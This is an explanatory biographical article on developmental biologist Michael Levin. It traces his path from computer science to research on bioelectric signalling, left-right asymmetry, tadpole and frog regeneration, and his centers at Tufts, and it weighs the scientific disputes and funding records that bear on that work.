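# Michael Levin's career: from computer science to developmental biology at Tufts

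## How did a computer science student become a developmental biologist?

Michael Levin (born 1969) is an American developmental and synthetic biologist at Tufts University, near Boston, where he holds the Vannevar Bush professorship and directs two research centers. He is known for experiments suggesting that all cells, not only nerve cells, use electrical signals to coordinate how a body is built. He is also known for helping to make xenobots, small moving clusters of living frog cells.

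### From programming to biology

Levin spent his first nine years in the Soviet Union, where his father wrote programs for the state weather service. His parents had faced anti-Semitism there, and in 1978 they left through a visa program for Soviet Jews, according to The New Yorker's *Persuading the Body to Regenerate Its Limbs* (2021). The family lived in Italy as refugees for three months, then settled in Lynn, Massachusetts. His father found a job at Compugraphic, a typesetting company, and brought home old equipment, including a computer.

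Levin told the podcast People Behind the Science that he was earning money from software before he started high school. He went to Tufts to study computer science and, while there, started a software company with his father. He decided that anyone who wanted to do something big in computing should know about the computations that occur in nature, so he added biology as a second major, and it became his main interest. The Levin Lab's *Principal Investigator* page lists Susan Ernst as his undergraduate research mentor. He finished both bachelor's degrees in 1992 and gave up the company to go to graduate school.

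His interest in electricity also came from a book. In 1986 he and his father visited the World's Fair in Vancouver, and in a used bookshop there he found *The Body Electric*, published the year before by the orthopedic surgeon Robert O. Becker. Some physiology explains why the book struck him. Every living cell maintains a membrane voltage, a small difference in electrical potential between its inside and outside. Two kinds of protein in the membrane set this voltage. Ion channels let charged atoms (ions) through, and ion pumps push them across. Nerve cells send messages by changing this voltage quickly. Bioelectric signaling is the broader idea that cells of any kind, including those in skin and gut, communicate through voltages and ion flows.

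Outside neuroscience and cardiology, that broader idea had gone out of fashion by the 1980s. Brownell explains in *Mike Levin on electrifying insights into how bodies form*, a profile for Harvard's Wyss Institute, that this was partly because the voltage vanishes when a cell dies, and the methods then transforming biology worked on dead, preserved tissue. Becker's book cited older papers reporting electrical signals in embryos, regenerating animals, and even plants and fungi. Levin had seen none of this in a modern textbook. In 2026 he told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that the book was a patchwork, some of it about the dangers of applied electric fields, and that the references had stunned him.

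By his own later account, Levin already had the question they answered. He had been reading about how electric circuits store memories and compute, with artificial intelligence in mind, and it seemed to him that evolution must have used electricity the same way long before there were brains. An embryo was a natural place to look, because it begins as one cell and builds itself into a body with a brain. Biologists use the term morphogenesis for how cells build the shape of a body or organ. Levin writes in his *Biographical Sketch* that his background was in engineering and computer science, with a focus on AI, and that he was always interested in what lets "bodies and minds" assemble themselves.

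This neat story comes almost entirely from Levin. He was telling a version of it by 2012, twenty years after the fact, when Belmont Media Center's *Meet Michael Levin, PhD* recorded him on his move from artificial intelligence to developmental biology. The electrical half has some support from a scientific review accepted in December 1996, in which Levin was already proposing that an embryo's own electric fields might help to tell its left side from its right. The best early evidence for the AI half is his computer science degree.

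Levin's biosketch dates his two bachelor's degrees from Tufts to May 1992, his Harvard PhD in genetics to May 1996 and the end of his postdoctoral training to July 2000. Tufts University's *Michael Levin* page also gives 1992 and 1996. These dates are better supported than those in a biography on the podcast directory Podchaser, which has him leaving Tufts in 1988 and Harvard in 1995. He was about nineteen in 1988, which looks more like the year he enrolled at Tufts.

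### The doctorate: telling left from right

At Harvard, Levin worked under the geneticist Clifford Tabin on left-right asymmetry, the consistent placement of certain organs on one side of the body. People look roughly symmetrical from the outside, but in nearly everyone the heart, stomach and spleen sit mostly to the left and the liver mostly to the right.

It is hard to see how an embryo could consistently tell left from right. Gravity, or the point where the sperm entered the egg, can mark out one end or one face of an embryo, but no cue on that scale marks out the left. Monsoro-Burq and Levin (2018), in *Avian models and the study of invariant asymmetry*, compare the difficulty to explaining over the telephone which hand is the left one, with no shared object to refer to. Between one person in 8,000 and one in 25,000 has their internal organs arranged in mirror image, and most of these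 people are healthy. So even if an asymmetrical body is useful, its consistent direction still needs explaining.

Before 1995, biologists knew something about when left-right asymmetry arises in the embryo but almost nothing about the molecules involved. Transplants in chick embryos had shown that the side of the heart depends on events during gastrulation, when a sheet of cells rearranges itself into layers. Breeders had one strain of mice in which half the offspring had reversed organs and another in which nearly all did, but nobody had isolated the genes responsible.

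The first clues came from other scientists, whom Levin credits in his review. Randy Johnson noticed that *Sonic hedgehog*, a gene known for its part in shaping limbs, was active unevenly in the gastrulating chick. Claudio Stern saw the same pattern in a gene for a receptor of activin, a signaling protein. Levin and his colleagues then went through other genes with known roles in development, staining embryos of the right age to see where each was active. Most were active symmetrically, but a few were active unevenly in and around Hensen's node, a small organizing center at the tip of the streak along the early embryo's midline.

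*A molecular pathway determining left-right asymmetry in chick embryogenesis* (1995), which appeared in the journal *Cell* with Levin as first author, described three one-sided genes: the activin receptor on the right, *Sonic hedgehog* on the left, and a chick relative of the mouse gene *nodal*, also on the left. The paper's larger claim was that these genes control one another in sequence. Levin's review puts activin itself at the start, and the chain then runs as follows:

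1. Activin appears on the right side of the node.
2. It switches on the receptor gene there, and switches off *Sonic hedgehog*, which until then was active throughout the node.
3. *Sonic hedgehog*, now active only on the left, switches on *nodal* in a small patch of cells beside the node.
4. *Nodal* soon comes on in a much larger area of the left flank, in contact with cells that will form the heart.

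The group worked out the order by putting an early signal on the wrong side and checking which later genes turned on or off. Activin-coated beads placed to the left of the node turned on the receptor gene there and turned off *Sonic hedgehog*, and *nodal* then did not turn on. Beads carrying follistatin, a protein that blocks activin, left *Sonic hedgehog* active on both sides. When the group supplied *Sonic hedgehog* on the right, *nodal* turned on there too.

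The treatments also affected the heart. Whether they removed *nodal* or put it on both sides, the heart looped in the normal direction in half the embryos and in the wrong direction in the other half. The hearts were well formed either way, so these genes evidently bias the direction in which the heart turns rather than build it. The doses of activin and *Sonic hedgehog* had probably differed a great deal, yet both produced an even split. Levin took this to mean that the heart responds to the presence or absence of a signal and does not compare amounts on the two sides. In further experiments, still unpublished when he wrote the review, *Sonic hedgehog* on both sides caused the directions of the heart, the gut and the turning of the whole embryo to vary independently. This condition, called heterotaxia, often comes with serious heart defects, unlike a full mirror image.

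The chain also explained an old puzzle, why one conjoined twin often has reversed organs. In 1996 Levin and colleagues proposed that when two embryos lie side by side, a signal from one side of an embryo can reach the wrong side of its neighbor. Experiments on twinned chick embryos supported this.

The work did not explain how the first gene in the chain comes to be active on only one side. Levin estimated that the pathway covered roughly the middle third of the process. Working out the later steps, in which each organ responds to the signal, seemed to require only more laboratory work. The earliest step seemed harder, because finding a gene that controls the first known gene only moves the question back, and at some point something other than gene activity has to determine the side. The pathway also did not explain well why some patients have two left sides or two right sides. Putting *nodal*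 on both sides of a chick should have produced a similar condition, but it produced random organ placement instead.

Not all of the chain carried over to other animals, either. Tabin (2006) reports in *The Key to Left-Right Asymmetry* that the uneven activity of *Sonic hedgehog* at the node occurs only in birds. *Nodal*, however, is active on the left in every major group of vertebrates that biologists have examined, and it is one-sided even in relatives of the sea urchin, though there on the right. Tabin calls the discovery of the pathway a turning point for the field. He supervised the work, so he is not a neutral judge, but his reason is solid. Nobody had identified a gene with left-right differences in its activity before, and afterwards researchers had a marker they could follow long before any organ took shape.

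The journal *Nature* took a similar view in 2004, when it included the 1995 paper in a retrospective selection of landmarks in the field. Levin's biosketch calls the paper a "Milestone in Developmental Biology in the last century." The podcast biography in Carroll's *Michael Levin on Growth, Form, Information, and the Self* describes a list of 100 milestones, a number the biosketch does not give. The discovery that the journal recognized was the joint work of several people.

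### Before the first one-sided gene

From 1996 to 2000, Levin was a research fellow with Mark Mercola in the department of cell biology at Harvard Medical School, where he looked for the missing first step. The candidate was the gap junction, a channel that lets ions and small molecules pass directly between neighboring cells. A family of proteins called connexins forms these channels.

Levin's review had sketched how gap junctions might turn an asymmetry inside single cells into a difference between the two sides of the body. In this proposal, a few cells of the early embryo have their ion pumps spread unevenly over their surfaces, so they behave like a battery, and gap junctions link the remaining cells into a path from one pole to the other. The voltage would drive charged molecules along the path, and they would pile up in one half of the embryo. The idea was speculative, but some earlier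 findings hinted that it might be right. Researchers had found that cells on the back side of a young frog embryo exchange more material through gap junctions than cells on the belly side, and one medical report had described a connexin mutation in several patients with misplaced organs.

Levin and Mercola (1998), in *Gap Junctions Are Involved in the Early Generation of Left–Right Asymmetry*, began by checking the difference in gap junction communication between the back and belly sides of embryos of the frog *Xenopus*. They injected a single cell with two dyes, a small one that fits through gap junctions and a large one that does not, and ten minutes later looked for neighboring cells that contained only the small dye. Cells that have not quite finished dividing share both dyes, and earlier tests with one dye could not distinguish this from passage through gap junctions. The small dye crossed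 in 41% of embryos on the back side and in 5% on the belly side.

They then disturbed this pattern by growing some embryos in drugs that close or open gap junctions. They injected others with RNA, the working copy of a gene, to make cells on one side produce either extra connexin or a modified connexin that blocks the channels. They kept the doses low enough for about nine embryos in ten to develop normally in other respects, and recorded the positions of the heart, gut and gall bladder once the embryos had grown into tadpoles.

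| Treatment | Embryos with a misplaced organ |
|---|---|
| None | about 1% |
| Drugs that close gap junctions (four tested) | 35–48% |
| Melatonin, which opens them | 18% |
| Hexanol, a close chemical relative of one of the four drugs that has little effect on gap junctions | 1% |
| Extra connexin, belly side | 22–33% |
| Extra connexin, back side | 2–9% |
| Blocking connexin, back side | 29% |
| Blocking connexin, belly side | 3% |
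| Blocking connexin plus a connexin it cannot block, back side | 9% |

Injections of a control RNA gave 6% on the belly side and 2% on the back. The drug results alone would be weak evidence, since any of these drugs may affect an embryo in other ways. The injections are more convincing because they did harm only where they opened channels that are normally shut or closed channels that are normally open, and because a connexin immune to the block undid most of the damage. Levin and Mercola concluded that an embryo needs both an open path around its back and a break in that path at the belly.

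The timing was consistent with gap junctions having an early role. Drugs that scrambled the organs' positions when given in the first day had no significant effect when given later, as the organs were forming. One experiment narrowed the sensitive period to between early cell division and the end of gastrulation, although its most striking figure, 58%, comes from only 14 embryos. The treatments also disturbed the frog's version of *nodal*, which put gap junctions before that gene in the chain of events. This evidence is less clear, because the gene's activity usually disappeared and seldom switched sides. A third of the untreated embryos also showed no detectable activity, even though nearly all of their siblings developed with their organs in the right places.

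Embryos at this stage are also easy to disrupt by accident. Levin told People Behind the Science that for about four months of his postdoctoral work, nearly a third of his control animals had organs on random sides, which made his results meaningless. The cause was a solution that somebody had made too acidic, though it had done no obvious harm to anyone else's experiments in the laboratory.

In 1999 Levin and Mercola returned to the chick to test the idea, because its early embryo is a flat disc of tens of thousands of cells and therefore easy to cut. As Monsoro-Burq and Levin describe it, they removed tissue from one flank, well away from the midline, and checked *nodal* activity in what remained. Left sides growing alone often failed to switch the gene on, while right sides growing alone often did switch it on, which they normally never do. The second result is stronger evidence because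 damage alone might stop a gene's activity but would be unlikely to start it in the wrong place. Neither half seems to have a fixed identity without the other. A connexin was present across the disc except along the midline streak, much as the frog results would predict, and when they suppressed it, *Sonic hedgehog* lost its normal sidedness.

This was good evidence that the two sides communicate before the one-sided genes turn on, but it revealed much less about what passes between them. According to the summary of a National Institutes of Health grant for the follow-up work, listed in the Grantome database, the data "do not provide a mechanism."

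Meanwhile, a rival explanation had appeared. In 1998 Nonaka and colleagues showed that tiny rotating hairs, or cilia, on the mouse embryo's node sweep fluid toward the left. Mice without this flow have randomly placed organs, and an artificial current is enough to determine which side the organs form on. By 2006 Tabin thought it extremely likely that this kind of flow starts the process in mammals. He did not think it could do so in frogs and chicks, where one-sided differences appear before there are any cilia, but he found his former student's gap-junction and ion models ingenious and "somewhat ad hoc" in their assumptions. The mechanism in frogs has since been disputed too. Biologists have found a cilia-driven flow there, and in one later set of experiments heptanol, one of the drugs Levin and Mercola had used, did its damage during that flow, not in the earlier period they had identified.

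The battery model required ion channels or pumps to set up the voltage and a small charged molecule for the voltage to move, but nobody had yet found either. The grant's Grantome entry for the next year lists both as targets. Levin pursued them in his own laboratory, which he opened when his fellowship ended in 2000.

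## How did his own laboratory begin, and why did it move to Tufts?

Levin opened his laboratory at the Forsyth Institute in Boston, which began as a dental infirmary for children and still specialized in research on the mouth and face. Forsyth was affiliated with the Harvard School of Dental Medicine, and its scientists could hold faculty posts there. Adams and Levin list both Forsyth and the dental school's department of oral and developmental biology as addresses in *Early Patterning of the Left/Right Axis*. Forsyth was a separate institution, though Brownell loosely calls it "Harvard's Forsyth Institute." It had its own ranks, so Levin was advancing through the ranks at both institutions at once.

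According to his biosketch, Levin became an assistant member of staff at Forsyth in 2000, an associate member in 2003 and a senior member, equivalent to a full professor, in 2007. He also became director of its Center for Regenerative and Developmental Biology in 2006. He rose more slowly at Harvard. The biosketch lists him as an assistant professor at the dental school until 2006 and an associate professor from 2008, but gives no rank for the time between. *Body Electric*, a 2007 Harvard Medical School news report, calls him an assistant professor, so he probably kept that rank until his promotion.

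### A stomach pump in the embryo

The battery model from Levin's postdoctoral years needed a source of voltage. Levin, Mercola and three others found a candidate in H+/K+-ATPase, a pump better known from the stomach. They described the search in *Asymmetries in H+/K+-ATPase and Cell Membrane Potentials Comprise a Very Early Step* (Levin, Thorlin and colleagues, 2002), published in *Cell*.

They began by testing drugs on frog embryos. In each experiment they divided one female's eggs into groups of about 100. One group grew in plain solution and the others in drugs that block particular channels or pumps. They washed the drugs out once the nervous system had begun to form, and later checked the position of each tadpole's heart, gut and gall bladder. If a drug randomized the positions of all three organs, one tadpole in eight would still be normal by chance, so at most 87.5% would have a misplaced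 organ. The actual share would be lower, because one organ's position affects its neighbor's and because the researchers kept the doses too low to cause other defects.

Many of the drugs had no specific effect on organ placement. Two that block potassium channels caused misplaced organs in 32% and 45% of embryos, which led the group to the H+/K+-ATPase, a pump that the stomach lining uses to make acid. Three drugs that block this pump, including the heartburn medicine omeprazole, caused misplaced organs in 30%, 42% and 51% of embryos. The rate was between 1% and 8% for five drugs aimed at other pumps and exchangers, and about 1% for untreated embryos.

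The pump pushes hydrogen ions, or protons, out of a cell and pulls potassium ions in. Potassium then leaks back out through its channels, taking positive charge with it and leaving the inside of the cell more negative.

The pump seemed to matter very early. One of the blockers misplaced organs in 42% of embryos exposed only until they had about 1,000 cells, and in no more than 5% of those first exposed after that. The researchers also stained embryos for the RNA that encodes part of the pump. It lay evenly around the top of the unfertilized egg, but by the four-cell stage, about two hours after fertilization, the left cell on the belly side had lost most of it. They knew of no earlier left-right difference in any vertebrate.

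Chick cells, by contrast, made the pump's RNA evenly on both sides, so if the pump mattered there, the difference between the sides had to lie in how it worked. Kenneth Robinson, a physicist turned biologist at Purdue University, helped Levin with this work. In *Aastha Jain Simes & I interview Ken Robinson*, an episode of Levin's podcast, Robinson recalled that he first heard of Levin when he received a large packet in the mail containing a bibliography of everything ever written about bioelectricity, which Levin had compiled as an undergraduate.

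Robinson first suggested pushing microelectrodes into cells on either side of the chick's midline, but the readings were too noisy. He then suggested a fluorescent dye that builds up in cells according to their voltage, so that the two sides could be compared in a single image. Thorleif Thorlin, a Swedish postdoctoral researcher in his laboratory, took on the project. Cells to the left of the streak glowed about 20% brighter than those to the right, which meant the insides of the left cells were some 10 to 20 millivolts less negative. The difference appeared before *Sonic hedgehog* expression became one-sided, and it soon faded.

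When the researchers added omeprazole or a potassium channel blocker, all seven embryos lit up on both sides. Chicks treated with pump blockers often had *Sonic hedgehog* active on both sides of the node or on neither. Of 28 treated embryos, 14% had reversed hearts, compared with none of 62 untreated ones.

Popular Science's *This scientist re-wires frogs to grow extra limbs* (2017) describes Levin as a "newly minted assistant professor" when he opened the chick images one morning in spring 2000, but his biosketch lists him as a postdoctoral fellow until July. The profile describes the images as cells telling each other left from right. The images alone showed only a difference in voltage, and the drug experiments connected the voltage to the organs.

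In the *Cell* paper, Levin and his colleagues did not claim to have found the first step, since something must put the pump, or its activity, on one side. Mice without certain genes for the pump had no reported defects in organ placement. The researchers suggested that another version of the pump might compensate, or that mice might use different pumps. They also had not yet identified the charged molecule that the voltage was supposed to push through gap junctions. Serotonin, better known as a chemical messenger in the brain, later became the main candidate.

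### The case for cilia

Many biologists already explained left-right asymmetry another way, by the rotating cilia that drive fluid leftward across the mouse embryo's node. Part of the appeal of this explanation is that a cilium's components fit together with only one handedness, so it always rotates the same way. This could give an embryo a consistent left without any earlier cue.

Pieper and Tsikolia (2025), in *Left-right symmetry breaking*, trace the idea to a 1976 report by Björn Afzelius on four men whose sperm could not swim. Their sperm tails lacked parts made of dynein, a motor protein that also makes cilia beat, and three of the men had mirror-image organs. Geneticists later found a fault in a dynein gene in mice with reversed organs. Biologists have since seen the flow in zebrafish as well as frogs and worked out much of how an embryo detects it. The current bends stationary cilia,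 which triggers bursts of calcium on the left and apparently lifts a block on *nodal* there.

Levin replied that the genetic evidence could be interpreted differently. In 2003, in *Motor protein control of ion flux*, he called the cilia model "intellectually satisfying" but thought it had practical and conceptual problems. Dynein and related motors also carry cargo inside cells, so a faulty motor gene might disrupt the arrangement of the organs by leaving ion pumps in the wrong place, well before any cilia form. The chick's early left-right differences also supported his view.

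Robinson measured proton flow more directly, with a moving electrode, and found that it already differed between left and right when a frog embryo had only two cells. Some of the drugs that caused misplaced organs also disrupted this difference. This is good evidence for an early asymmetry, but it comes from Levin's collaborators and does not show that later steps depend on that asymmetry.

A group at the University of Hohenheim in Germany then challenged the frog results. Walentek, Beyer and colleagues (2012), in *ATP4a Is Required for Wnt-Dependent Foxj1 Expression and Leftward Flow in Xenopus*, found the pump evenly distributed in early embryos. They agreed that an embryo without a working pump misplaces its organs, but they attributed this to its failure to set up the cilia-driven flow properly. Blum, Walentek and colleagues (2012), in *Serotonin and ATP4 are required for Wnt signaling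 and cilia-driven leftward flow*, reached the same conclusion about serotonin.

This would explain most of the 2002 drug results in frogs without requiring an early voltage difference. It fits less well with the report from Levin's group that the blockers did almost no damage during gastrulation, when the embryo is preparing the tissue that will carry the cilia.

There is also evidence against another proposed early mechanism, which is based on the cell's internal skeleton. In *Abnormal left-right organizer and laterality defects in Xenopus embryos*, Petri, Nordbrink and colleagues (2022) gave frog embryos a drug that inhibits formin, a protein that helps to build that skeleton. Doses during the first cell divisions had no effect on organ placement, but later doses did and also deformed the ciliated tissue.

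But cilia cannot be the whole answer, because, as Pieper and Tsikolia point out, chick and pig embryos lack the structures needed for the flow. In the chick, cells in the node rotate before expression of the known genes becomes one-sided, and drug experiments suggest that this movement needs the same proton pump that Levin's group had implicated. Asai, Sinha and colleagues detected differences between the two sides of the chick embryo even before the node forms (*Bilateral cellular flows display asymmetry prior to left–right organizer formation*, 2025).

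In *Wnt and Nodal asymmetries stratify mouse laterality phenotypes*, Ochandorena-Saa, Perthame and colleagues (2026) studied mutant mice whose cilia produce no detectable flow. At birth, 70% had normally placed organs, 15% had a mirror-image arrangement and 15% had a mixture. The researchers proposed that the flow only biases the direction of an asymmetry that some other mechanism generates. They did not test ion pumps, so the result does not show that Levin was right, but it leaves open a role for something besides cilia.

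Both camps accept that the pump affects organ placement in frogs, but they disagree about when and how. Cilia-driven flow has much stronger evidence in mice, fish and frogs, while Levin's claim that a frog embryo can tell left from right within two hours remains unsettled. Pieper and Tsikolia write that biologists still have to fit the early frog asymmetries into their models.

### Regrowing a tail

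The argument over timing was part of Levin's wider difficulty in presenting his bioelectric work in mainstream academic science, which he discussed in the American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Michael Levin* (2020). In 2008 he complained that the emphasis on stem cells and biochemical factors had held back other ways of controlling growth. Robinson, who entered the field decades before him, met resistance too. Other biologists tended to assume that cells communicate through chemicals that diffuse between them. Robinson also admitted that he and his colleagues had never shown natural electric fields guiding cells inside an intact embryo.

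Adams, Masi and Levin (2007) reported tail regrowth in *Xenopus* tadpoles, a result easier to show a skeptic than a voltage difference, in *H+ pump-dependent changes in membrane voltage*, published in *Development*. Dany Adams was a research associate at the dental school, and Alessio Masi had been a postdoctoral fellow. The tadpoles can replace an amputated tail complete with muscle, spinal cord and blood vessels, but they lose this ability for a short period of development called the refractory period.

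The researchers first looked for what normal regrowth needs. They amputated tails before the refractory period, put the tadpoles in various drugs and graded each tail a week later, from 0 for no regrowth to 3 for a perfect tail. They then multiplied each grade by the percentage of tadpoles that received it and added the results to score each dish from 0 to 300. A drug that blocks the V-ATPase, another proton pump, cut the score from 216 to 49. The wounds still healed, the rest of the body grew normally and no extra cells died, so the drug's effect was not just general poisoning. A defective pump component that disables the V-ATPase also prevented regrowth.

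Next they gave tadpoles a yeast proton pump that the drug cannot block, and it tripled the score of drugged animals. The yeast pump works only in the cell's outer membrane, so the V-ATPase evidently mattered because it pumps protons out of the cell, not because of some other function.

They then tracked the cells' voltage with a dye. Six hours after amputation, the cells at the stump were less negative inside than those in the rest of the tail. By then the stump cells had also begun to make the V-ATPase pump, and within a day their voltage had largely recovered. Tadpoles in the refractory period also made the pump, but their voltage did not recover, so something seemed to be stopping their own pump from working.

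This led to the main experiment, in which the researchers injected RNA for the yeast pump into embryos at the one- or two-cell stage, let them grow, and amputated their tails in the refractory period. Of the tadpoles with the yeast pump, 36% regrew at least part of a tail, compared with 15% of controls. Regrowth was good or perfect in 18%, compared with 5% of controls. The comparison included 103 animals. In those that regrew a tail, the voltage at the stump had recovered.

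The effect was clear, but nearly two-thirds of the treated tadpoles regrew nothing. The tadpoles also received the RNA days before the injury, so the experiment did not show that it could treat an existing wound. Other researchers had already overcome the refractory period another way, by activating known chemical signaling pathways. It is also uncertain how much of the effect comes from voltage. A toxin that disrupts the voltage by a different route lowered the score by only a third, much less than the pump blocker did, although the researchers had to limit the dose to keep the animals healthy.

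Levin told Harvard Medical School that he and his colleagues had supplied "one bit of information: hydrogen flow 'on,'" and that the tadpole did the rest. Adams contrasted this with attempts to repair spinal cords using batteries, where a doctor has to decide how strong a current to use and when to stop. Such a switch would be useful in medicine, but it need not carry any information about what to build. Tabin made a related point to Popular Science years later, saying that cells might need channel proteins to make a decision without those proteins being its "linchpin." In the tail experiment, though, the yeast pump still led nerve fibers to grow up to the wound's edge in 25 of 30 tadpoles whose tails failed to regrow, which hints that the pump was more than a switch.

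Richard Borgens of Purdue called the experiments "very elegant" in Blackman's *Electricity can spark regeneration*, a news report in *The Scientist*. He had spent years applying electric currents to injured spinal cords, so he was a sympathetic judge. *The spark of life* (2007), a commentary in the journal *Science STKE*, was more reserved. It noted that nobody knew what the proton flow did next, but suggested that the work could reopen the controversial question of electric fields in regeneration.

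### The return to Tufts

In November 2008 Tufts University announced that Levin was returning as a professor of biology. He explained in the announcement that his research drew on psychology, computer science, engineering and physics as well as biology, and that he wanted more chances to work across those fields. Some of his collaborators were also already at Tufts. He was working on limb regeneration with the biomedical engineer David Kaplan, and a month earlier he had published a study with the neurobiologist Barry Trimmer and others. They had disrupted a bioelectric signal in frog embryos, which caused cancer-like behavior in some of the cells.

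Fifteen researchers moved with him, including Adams, who became a research associate professor, and five postdoctoral fellows. They formed the Tufts Center for Regenerative and Developmental Biology, which kept the name of his Forsyth center except for the first word. Its stated subjects were embryonic asymmetry, the control of regeneration for medical use, and the storage of information in cells and organs. Information storage was the newest subject and the closest to his training in computing. The group was already studying how flatworms store and process memories while they regrow their heads.

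In May 2010 Tufts University announced a federal grant of about $9.5 million to build laboratories for about 70 biologists at 200 Boston Avenue in Medford, where several of its biomedical engineers already worked. The grant was for the whole biology department, not just Levin's center.

That announcement is also one reason sources disagree about when he moved. It says he came to Tufts "last year," meaning 2009, but his biosketch dates his professorship and the new center to 2008 and lists him as director of the Forsyth center until 2009. The most likely explanation is that Tufts appointed him in late 2008 and the laboratory finished moving the next year.

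He kept ties to both of his old employers. The biosketch lists him as an associate professor of developmental biology at Harvard until 2013 and a senior research investigator at Forsyth until 2018.

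## What are the Allen Discovery Center and his Wyss Institute post, and who works with him?

In 2016 Levin opened a second center at Tufts with money from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. On March 23 Allen announced in Washington that he would put $100 million into the biosciences over ten years. His new foundation, the Paul G. Allen Frontiers Group, made its first two center grants to Levin and to a Stanford team that planned to model how bacteria infect immune cells. Allen wanted to pay for unconventional research that was hard to fund elsewhere, and he expected setbacks, according to Xconomy's *In Boston, Paul Allen Aimed to Boost Bioscience’s “Tempo of Discovery”*.

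Levin told the student newspaper The Tufts Daily that the Frontiers Group invited him to speak, and he gave his opinion about the most interesting new frontier in biology with "no idea that there was a grant to be had." He was later invited to apply.

### Reading and writing a code

The center's full name is the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University for Reading and Writing the Morphogenetic Code. The morphogenetic code is Levin's name for the information, above the level of genes, by which groups of cells determine what shape to build. The center's website, *Reading and Writing the Morphogenetic Code*, compares a cell's proteins to hardware. The genome specifies the proteins, and the code is a layer of computation between them and the finished anatomy. Researchers would read the code by working out which signals in a tissue correspond to which shape, and write it by changing those signals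 so that the cells build something else.

In its founding announcement, the Paul G. Allen Frontiers Group (2016) said the team would study how a body detects damage, computes the steps needed to restore the tissue, and decides when to stop growing. An experiment that Levin's group reported the same month illustrates what writing might involve. The researchers used light to control electrical signals among cells in frogs, which prevented tumors from forming and reversed some that had already formed.

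Levin's earlier experiments had shown that changing the voltage of cells can affect what they build. The word "code" goes further, because it implies that cells store something like a description of their target shape. Sergei Mirkin, then chair of the biology department, told The Tufts Daily that Levin's view was prominent but "still an unorthodox point of view" and by no means dominant. He spoke as a supporter, in an article about a grant his department had just won.

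The older Tufts center, which Levin brought with him from Forsyth, studies development and regeneration broadly. The Allen center focused on a single question and had a large private grant and partners at other universities, including Harvard, Princeton, the University of Chicago and Tel Aviv University. Tufts Now's *Tufts Receives $10 Million to Study Life Sciences* put the team at more than a dozen people from Levin's laboratory and about nine from elsewhere. The Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University's *Our Team* lists Kaplan, Adam Cohen, Jessica Whited, Stas Shvartsman, Oded Rechavi and Clifford Tabin among the founding members. Tabin had supervised Levin's doctorate and later questioned some of his electrical models. Levin expected most of his existing group to take part, so the two centers shared many people.

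### How much money, and for how long?

Sources give the size of the grant as $10 million, $20 million or $30 million. All three figures come from the formula that the Allen Institute describes for its discovery centers:

| Part of the formula | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First four years | $10 million | $10 million |
| Possible second four years | $10 million | $20 million |
| Matching money from partners in the second phase | $10 million | $30 million |

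Only the first $10 million was certain. The founding announcement mentioned "the potential for $20 million over eight years," while Tufts Now reported that each center would receive up to $30 million. When Allen's group funded another center the following year, GeekWire explained that a center had to apply for the second phase.

It is unclear whether Tufts received the second $10 million. The Allen Institute lists the center as active from 2016 to 2022, which is two years longer than the first phase and two years shorter than both phases together. Either a partial renewal or permission to spend the first grant more slowly could explain those dates. The Stanford center, which started at the same time, has an end date of 2021.

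The Tufts center is still open, and Levin directs it. In late 2020 its home page described it as "generously supported by" the Frontiers Group, according to a copy posted as SysCoI's *Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University* (2020). The current site says only that the center was founded with the group's support. No public source identifies who pays its running costs now.

Levin found other large funders for individual projects. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Re-training Molecular Networks* records a grant to him of $3,922,051, from April 2022 to March 2026, to study learning in gene regulatory networks, which are sets of genes that switch one another on and off. Levin's group had found that computer models of these networks could show at least six forms of learning, and the grant was to test whether networks in living cells can do the same. If they can, doctors might one day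 train cells to respond to drugs that are now too toxic to use. The grant was for this project only and has ended, so it does not explain how the center is funded.

### A post at the Wyss Institute

Levin has also been an associate faculty member at Harvard's Wyss Institute for Biologically Inspired Engineering since 2010. The institute develops technologies based on how living things work and tries to bring them into use outside the laboratory. Its staff includes business specialists who help researchers prepare inventions for sale, as the Wyss Institute's *Alex Li on enabling technology translation* (2026) describes.

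His Wyss post is an affiliation, and his professorship is at Tufts. The Wyss Institute's *20-ish Questions with Michael Levin* makes this distinction, but some biographies do not. The heading of a profile by the organization Helena calls him "Distinguished Professor: Tufts and Harvard University," although the text correctly describes him as a Tufts professor and Wyss associate. Levin held a separate associate professorship at Harvard until 2013, which may have added to the confusion.

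### Regrowing frog legs with David Kaplan

An adult *Xenopus* frog that loses a leg usually grows only a spike of cartilage in its place. Kaplan's and Levin's groups spent years trying to improve this regrowth by treating the wound. Golding, Guay and colleagues (2016), in *A Tunable Silk Hydrogel Device for Studying Limb Regeneration*, described a device that holds a soft gel made with silk protein against the stump. The gel contracted and pulled on the animal, so they adjusted its properties to keep the frog comfortable. The researchers then tried the hormone progesterone, which improved regrowth, but the new limb was still poorly formed.

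They reported a much better result in *Science Advances* in 2022, with Nirosha Murugan, who had been a postdoctoral fellow in Levin's laboratory, as first author. They amputated a hind leg through the thigh and an hour later fitted the stump with a silicone cap called a BioDome. The silk gel inside it contained five drugs:

- brain-derived neurotrophic factor, a protein that helps nerve cells grow and survive
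- growth hormone
- retinoic acid, which helps to pattern limbs in embryos
- resolvin D5, which reduces inflammation
- 1,4-DPCA, which limits the collagen that forms scars

The researchers removed the device after 24 hours and gave no further treatment. Over the next 18 months, the treated frogs regrew limbs with skin, bone, blood vessels and nerves. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *Imperfectly Regrowing a Frog Limb Using Growth Factors to Change Cell Behavior*, these limbs were significantly more complex, and better at sensation and movement, than what the untreated and control frogs grew. Tissue from early regrowth also showed activity in several signaling pathways that embryos use to build their bodies.

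Murugan called the result "an almost complete limb" in GEN's *Five-Drug Cocktail and Wearable Bioreactor Enable Regrowth of Amputated Adult Frog Leg*. Regrowth took many months, and Levin told Lansdowne in *Drug Cocktail Enables Frogs To Regenerate Amputated Limbs* that this makes the frogs a poor system for screening drugs quickly.

The study fits Levin's view that a brief signal can start a building program the body already has. It is much weaker evidence for an electrical code, since none of the five drugs works mainly by changing ion channels or pumps. The earlier tail experiments, in which the researchers added a proton pump, tested that idea more directly.

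The treatment may also affect the brain. In *Limb-localized induction of regeneration reshapes brain and amputation-site transcriptional states*, Russell, Miller and colleagues (2026) analyzed gene activity in brains and stumps from 18 frogs in the same experiment. Nine had worn the drug-filled device, and nine had lost a leg and received no device. Between one day and one week after treatment, the activity of 932 genes changed in the brains of treated frogs, compared with nine genes in the others. When the researchers compared the two groups directly, however, only 29 genes differed on the first day and 32 at one week. Each group had just three frogs at each time point. The comparison also left out frogs that wore the device without drugs, so it cannot separate the effects of the drugs and the device, or show that the brain helps the leg regrow.

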